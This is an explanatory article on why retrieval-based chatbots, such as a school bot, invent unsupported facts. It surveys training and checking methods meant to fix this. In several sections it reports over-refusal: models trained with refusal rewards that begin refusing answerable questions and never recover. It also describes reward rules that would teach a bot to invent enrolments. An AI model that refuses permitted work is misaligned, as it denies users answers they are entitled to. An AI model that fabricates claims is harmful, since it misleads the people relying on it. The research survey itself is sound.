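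Ten unanswerable questions are too few to measure rates precisely, and replies that mix a refusal with information are hard to score. In *MARO*, an automatic judge matched people's judgments of whether a reply was a refusal in only 45 of 80 cases, while a rule-based program matched them in 67. A school that tests conditional replies should therefore have people check whether each one makes a claim about Asha or only about the schools.

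## Can training, or a check on the finished answer, fix the fault?

Developers can train a model to refuse more often, or use software to check each reply before the user sees it. Both methods have reduced unsupported answers in tests. But much of the training rewards correct answers whether or not the passages support them, and researchers have scored many of the checks against labels that miss errors like the invented enrolment.

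### Training on "I don't know"

R-tuning builds its training examples from a model's own mistakes. The developer asks the model questions with known answers, without giving it any passages, and records which ones it gets wrong. The model then trains on the same questions. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the target reply is the right answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a softer version, in which every target contains the right answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

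In-context fine-tuning puts passages into the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues tried several mixtures of passages. When the prompts contained only irrelevant passages, they trained the model to give the right answer if it could produce it from memory and to say "I don't know" otherwise. When the prompts contained only useful passages, they trained it to always give the right answer.

This table shows how often Qwen 2.5 7B refused after each kind of training. The third column follows from the paper's other rates.

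| Training | Only irrelevant passages, answer known from memory | Only irrelevant passages, answer not known | One useful passage among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 37% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 76% | 7.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 58% | 23.0% |
| In-context, useful passages | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues count the refusals in the second column as over-refusals. By that measure, R-tuning greatly increased over-refusal, while in-context fine-tuning reduced it.

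For a bot meant to answer only from its documents, all the refusals in the second and third columns are correct, and R-tuning produced the most of them. The last column shows the real over-refusals, and R-tuning caused fewer of these than in-context training on irrelevant passages did.

That damage would probably be greater for a school bot, because the model can't answer any question about Northfield from memory. On questions it couldn't answer from memory, the version trained on irrelevant passages refused about 29% of the time even when the prompt contained a useful passage. The training had tied refusal to whether the model could answer from memory.

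Neither R-tuning nor in-context training on irrelevant passages reliably improved accuracy or calibration. Overall accuracy here counts correct answers plus refusals of questions the model didn't know. With only irrelevant passages, it rose from 29.0% to 45.7% after R-tuning and to 62.0% after in-context training. With one useful passage, it fell from 86.3% to 83.0% after R-tuning and to 78.7% after in-context training. When all the passages were irrelevant, confidence best matched accuracy in two versions that never refused to answer.

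### Pairing a refusal with a bad answer

Another approach trains the model to prefer one of two replies to the same prompt. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, used it to build a training set called Trust-Align.

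The researchers started with about 10,000 questions and retrieved documents for each. To make a question unanswerable, they chose documents that resembled the ones containing the answer but didn't help answer it. Pairing the questions with different documents produced about 70,000 combinations. They then ran a small Llama model, already trained on the source data, on every combination, and about 40,000 of its replies contained some kind of error. In 13,067 replies it answered when it should have refused, and in 8,786 it refused when it should have answered.

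The team kept the worse half of these replies, about 19,000, and paired each with a good one. The good reply was a refusal if the documents were insufficient and an answer with citations if they were sufficient. For the school bot, one pair would have a refusal as the good reply and the Lakeview reply as the bad one. Another would have an answer giving Northfield's curriculum as the good reply and a refusal as the bad one. The second pair matters because a model trained only on the first kind could learn to refuse everything.

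After this training, Llama 3 8B correctly refused more often than a model trained with FRONT, an earlier method for improving citations. Song and colleagues report increases of 24%, 48% and 46% on three question sets. FRONT is a weak comparison because its developers did not measure refusals. The test questions also came from the same three collections as the training questions, so the gains on a school's own documents could be smaller.

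Training improved the correctness of the answers for all nine models on one question set, but for only five on another and two on the third. The team thinks the results were mixed partly because an untrained model can raise its score by answering from memory.

Muhamed and colleagues also found an advantage for DPO in their study of refusals. They compared DPO-trained versions of OLMo 2, an open model, with versions trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example replies. The DPO versions had higher refusal accuracy at every size. The gain was largest, 3.4-fold, at 7 billion parameters, which was also the only size at which DPO did not improve answer accuracy.

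Even so, the smallest DPO version refused and gave the right reason on only 5.1% of unanswerable questions, and the largest did so on 19.3%. The comparison is evidence that training can change refusal behaviour, but these models were still far from reliable.

### Rewarding refusals

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes the better replies more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each reply with the others in its group:

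advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes two replies to the question about Asha, one that invents an enrolment and one that refuses. If only a correct answer earns a reward, both replies get the same score and the model learns nothing from the difference. To separate them, *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so the refusal scores higher than the invented enrolment.

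This is the one-point penalty from the argument about benchmarks, applied during training, so refusing earns more on average than answering whenever the chance of being right is below one half. *TIAR* (2026) replaces the fixed 0 for a refusal with a reward that depends on how often the model's attempts at the question succeed. A refusal earns +1 if all the attempts fail and −1 if they all succeed.

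The three fixed rewards can also teach a model to refuse too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model may start refusing heavily early in training and never recover. Once every reply in a group is a refusal, they all score 0, so the advantages are zero and training no longer moves the model back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and lists several other teams that ran into them. Its proposed fix resembles a method that rewards correct answers and well-calibrated confidence but has no separate reward for refusing.

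*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses the problem by adjusting the reward for refusing during training. This reward starts at 1 minus the estimated chance of answering the question correctly. It falls towards −1 if the model refuses too often across a batch of questions, and rises towards +1 if the model refuses too rarely.

Training can teach a model to admit uncertainty. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely refused to answer at first. After training with a reward that favoured admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer, it refused 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall. It would otherwise have got most of these wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original level.

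But all these rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, not on whether the passages support it. If 60% of the pupils people ask about attend Lakeview, then naming Lakeview's curriculum for an unlisted pupil earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 under the *TruthRL* rule. A refusal earns 0, so training would teach the bot to make up Lakeview enrolments.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reward the judgement about the passages instead. They run several retrievers on each question. In half of the resulting examples, they make sure that the supporting passage is present. In the other half, they remove it and put a distracting passage in its place. The model must begin its reply either by quoting its evidence or by marking the evidence as insufficient, and it earns points in stages:

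| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgement of the passages | 0.5 |
| Correctly marks the evidence as insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly quotes evidence and answers | 1.5, plus up to *c* for accuracy |

A bot that quoted the Lakeview passage as evidence about Asha would earn 0.5, even if she did go there, while one that marked the passages as insufficient would earn 1.5.

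The rule still leans towards answering. Let *s* be the model's estimate of the chance that the passages are sufficient. If it expects to earn the full accuracy bonus whenever they are, quoting evidence has a higher expected reward than marking it insufficient when

*s*(1 + *c*) > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1 / (2 + *c*)

With *c* = 1, the model should answer whenever it estimates that the passages have more than a one in three chance of being sufficient. A school that worries more about invented enrolments than lost answers would want a higher threshold, which it could get by increasing the reward for a correct "insufficient".

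*GRACE* also lets the model add a best guess from memory, with a warning to the user, after it marks the evidence as insufficient. Training neither rewards nor penalizes this guess, so the bot could correctly report that the passages were insufficient and then name Lakeview anyway. If a bot is meant to answer only from the documents, software should replace its whole reply with a refusal whenever that mark appears. Zhao and colleagues report that a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 annotated examples, had better overall accuracy than much larger models on two question sets.

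### Two kinds of training that could make it worse

Amiraz and colleagues used the distracting passages they had collected to train two small Llama models. Each of the 800 training questions came with five passages. For half of the questions, one passage was relevant and the other four were the most distracting ones available. For the other half, all five were distracting. In both cases, the models were trained to give the correct answer.

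The team compared this with training on ordinary search results. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that were not in the training data:

| Training passages | Correct when no passage was relevant | Correct when one was |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.8% | 86.4% |
| Ordinary search results | 56.8% | 87.1% |
| Reranked search results | 58.4% | 87.5% |
| Hard distractors | 68.9% | 87.0% |

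Nearly all the benefit of hard distractors came from questions whose passages lacked the answer. The model became better at ignoring misleading text and answering from knowledge stored in its parameters, which is useful for trivia. A bot confined to its documents should refuse all of those questions, so the rise from 39.8% to 68.9% would mean more unsupported answers.

Applying the same training method to school records would be worse. The training data would contain a question about a pupil, five passages that do not mention her, and her true curriculum as the target answer. Since the model could not know the curriculum, it could only learn to guess. The obvious change is to keep the hard distractors but train the model to refuse whenever no passage is relevant. Amiraz and colleagues did not test that, and it might not be enough by itself, because Joren and colleagues' small model refused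 less often after they trained it on a mixture of answers and "I don't know".

Training a model to follow its passages seems closer to what the school needs. *Faithfulness-QA*, by Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), contains 99,094 examples for this purpose. Software makes them by finding the answer to a question in a passage and replacing it with another name of the same type. One altered passage gives David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" instead of Chicago. The target answer is Amritsar, so a model that answers "Chicago" is using its memory instead of the passage.

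Such training might stop a school bot from answering "Geneva" when the documents don't give the origin of the International Baccalaureate. It would do little to prevent the Lakeview reply, because that reply does take its curriculum from a passage. Every passage in *Faithfulness-QA* contains an answer, so the correct output is never a refusal. A model could do well by copying a name of the right type from the passage, which would answer Asha's question with one of the three curricula.

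A better training set for the school bot would include passages in which software has changed the entity a fact belongs to. If the question is about Northfield and the only passage is about Lakeview, the target answer should be a refusal. Ju and colleagues have not yet trained or tested a model on their data, so the benefit of this training is a prediction.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

A check on the finished reply works with any model, including one the developer can't train. One common kind tests whether a passage entails a claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

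Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed version of this check in *RT4CHART*. A language model splits the reply into claims that make sense on their own. A judging model compares each claim with overlapping blocks of text, 25 sentences long by default, and then with the full set of passages. It labels the claim "entailed", "contradicted" or "baseless", meaning that nothing in the passages supports it. One contradicted or baseless claim is enough to reject the whole reply.

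If the school bot replies that Asha Rao attends Lakeview School, which follows the Cambridge curriculum, the check should produce this:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Asha Rao attends Lakeview School | Baseless |
| Lakeview School follows the Cambridge curriculum | Entailed |

The second round uses the full text because the support for a claim may be spread across it. In the researchers' example, one sentence limits an extension to free trials, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives its length as seven days. No block contains all three sentences, so the first round labels a correct claim about the extension baseless, and the second round corrects the label. An answer that combined an enrolment list with a page about Northfield could also need this second check.

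Short replies are harder to check. If the bot says only "She follows the Cambridge curriculum", the model that splits the reply cannot replace "She" with "Asha Rao", because it receives the reply without the question. A developer should first combine the question and reply into one full statement, "Asha Rao follows the Cambridge curriculum", and then check that statement.

Yu and colleagues tested their method on two corrected versions of RAGTruth, a collection of model replies in which annotators had marked unsupported text. RAGTruth++ covers 408 replies and RAGTruth-Enhance covers 2,675.

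| Test set | Judging model | Rejected replies that were bad | Bad replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% |
| RAGTruth++ | GLM-4.7 | 80.8% | 98.3% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | GLM-4.7 | 66.3% | 99.2% |

The stronger judge, GLM-4.7, let very few bad replies through, but on the larger set a third of the replies it rejected were fine. If bad replies were rarer in a real chatbot, an even larger share of the judge's rejections would be mistakes. Checking a reply with GPT-4o mini cost about one cent.

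The best competing detector, a commercial product from Vectara, caught only 26.9% of the bad replies in RAGTruth++. Splitting the reply into claims accounts for less than half of the gap between that detector and the full method. When the team gave GPT-4o mini the passages and the reply in a single prompt, it caught 63.0%, with slightly fewer false alarms. Splitting helped much more with finding the faulty words. The overlap score with the text people had marked was 40.4% for the full method and 8.1% for the single prompt.

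Software also has to respond sensibly when a check rejects an answer. If it deletes only the unsupported claim, the relative who asks about Asha receives the sentence "Lakeview School follows the Cambridge curriculum". The documents support that sentence, but it still suggests that Asha goes there. Replacing the whole reply with a refusal is safer.

### When all the names are in the documents

The entity check by Jia and colleagues looks at each name, number and noun phrase in a reply instead of at whole claims. It picks the stretch of the passages that fits the item best and calculates a support score:

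support = *w*₁ · (same words) + *w*₂ · (similar meaning) + *w*₃ · (same numbers + bonus)

The weights *w* depend on the type of item. The method adds the bonus if the stretch contains key terms from the question, and subtracts a penalty for explicit contradictions. It then recalculates the score without the best stretch, and with changes to punctuation, capitals, spacing and symbols. If the score drops sharply after one of these changes, it probably came from an accidental match.

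The exact matches for "Lakeview School" and "Cambridge curriculum" would score well, with a bonus because the passage contains "curriculum", a key term in Asha's question. Changing the punctuation or spacing would not affect this. Removing the best stretch could lower the score if only one passage mentioned Lakeview, but it would also lower the score of a correct answer about Northfield drawn from a single passage. Nothing in the documents contradicts the enrolment either.

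The check might still catch the reply because of the name "Asha Rao", which no passage contains. There are several ways for that to fail. The reply may call her "she", which leaves no name to look up. A simpler check may search the whole prompt, where it will find her name in the question. Or the documents may mention her for some other reason, as in the second row below:

| What the passages contain about Asha | Are all the names in the passages? | Do they support "Asha Rao attends Lakeview School"? |
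|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No, unless the check also searches the question | No |
| Asha Rao won the long jump | Yes | No |
| Asha Rao of Northfield Academy won the long jump | Yes | No, they point to another school |
| Asha Rao joined Lakeview School in September | Yes | Yes |

A check must therefore test the relation between the names. The software can write the claim that Asha Rao attends Lakeview School as attends(Asha Rao, Lakeview School) and require a passage that states this relation between the two, or several passages that together imply it. It should do the same for each relation in the reply, because a person's name in one passage and a curriculum in another do not show that the two are related.

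In tests so far, checks on relations have not always done better than checks on entities. Jia and colleagues trained models to reproduce the verdicts of their entity-checking method and measured AUROC, here the chance that a bad reply gets a higher risk score than a good one. Over three sets of replies, Llama 2 13B averaged 87.6%, while RefChecker, which breaks each claim into two entities and the relation between them, averaged 75.6%. The results show that checking entities catches many ordinary errors, but not whether it would catch an invented link between real names, because the researchers did not report results for that error separately.

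An entailment judge can also make the mistake it is supposed to catch. It is a language model too. For question answering, Yu and colleagues give it the user's question, which presupposes that Asha follows some curriculum. They found that their method sometimes accepted a firm claim when the passage was only tentative.

### Errors that the old labels missed

The test data for these checks may have hidden the problem. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the original *RAGTruth* from nearly 18,000 replies by six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models. Two annotators marked each reply independently and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained an error. Both could have overlooked the same errors, so this agreement doesn't prove that the labels were good.

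When other annotators went over the 408 replies that became RAGTruth++, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the full test set. A language model flagged 1,546 replies where it disagreed with the old labels, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. In 676 of them, they found errors where the original annotators had marked none.

They sorted the 3,540 newly marked errors by type:

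| Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.62% |
| Mistake in numbers or logic | 900 | 25.42% |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.54% |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.08% |
| Other | 366 | 10.34% |

The first and third types make up more than half. In one unsupported generalisation, the source described a country as the easiest place from which to enter another, but the model wrote that it was a "common route". In one inference stated as fact, the model turned the source's tentative discussion of whether a fraternity could sue a magazine into firm conclusions. The invented enrolment belongs with these errors because the reply uses names and facts from the passage and stays on the subject, but goes one step further than the text supports.

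A detector that correctly flags such an error gets a false alarm on its record under the old labels, while one that misses it loses nothing. The effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose that one detector finds only the 86 errors with old labels in RAGTruth++, and another finds 700 of the 865, including those 86:

| Invented detector | Precision and recall, old labels | Precision and recall, new labels |
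|---|---|---|
| Finds 86 errors | 100% and 100% | 100% and 10% |
| Finds 700 errors | 12% and 100% | 100% and 81% |

Precision is the share of flagged text that is wrong, and recall is the share of errors found. A developer using the old labels would choose the first detector, which misses nine errors in ten. Using them to set an existing detector's cut-off would also make it too lenient. A detector trained on them, like the Llama 2 model that Niu and colleagues trained, may learn to accept small unsupported steps.

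The same problem may affect the entity check's results. One of its three test sets was the original RAGTruth, where Llama 2 13B scored 87.9%. Part of that score may come from the model agreeing with annotators who had missed this kind of error.

The two researchers reviewed only the replies that the language model had flagged, plus a sample of 70 others, so the new labels probably still omit errors that both the model and the original annotators missed. Detectors that rely on similar models may also score higher than they should on these labels. GPT-4o mini caught 92.0% of the bad replies in the researchers' own set, but 71.8% in RAGTruth++, which came from a different team.

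A school can avoid both sets of labels by writing its own test. It could invent 200 pupils and write a reply for each that names a listed school and that school's real curriculum. For half of the pupils, the passages would include a matching enrolment record, and for the other half, only a sports result that names the pupil. A check that only looks for names would accept all 200 replies, while a good one would reject the 100 about pupils with no enrolment record.
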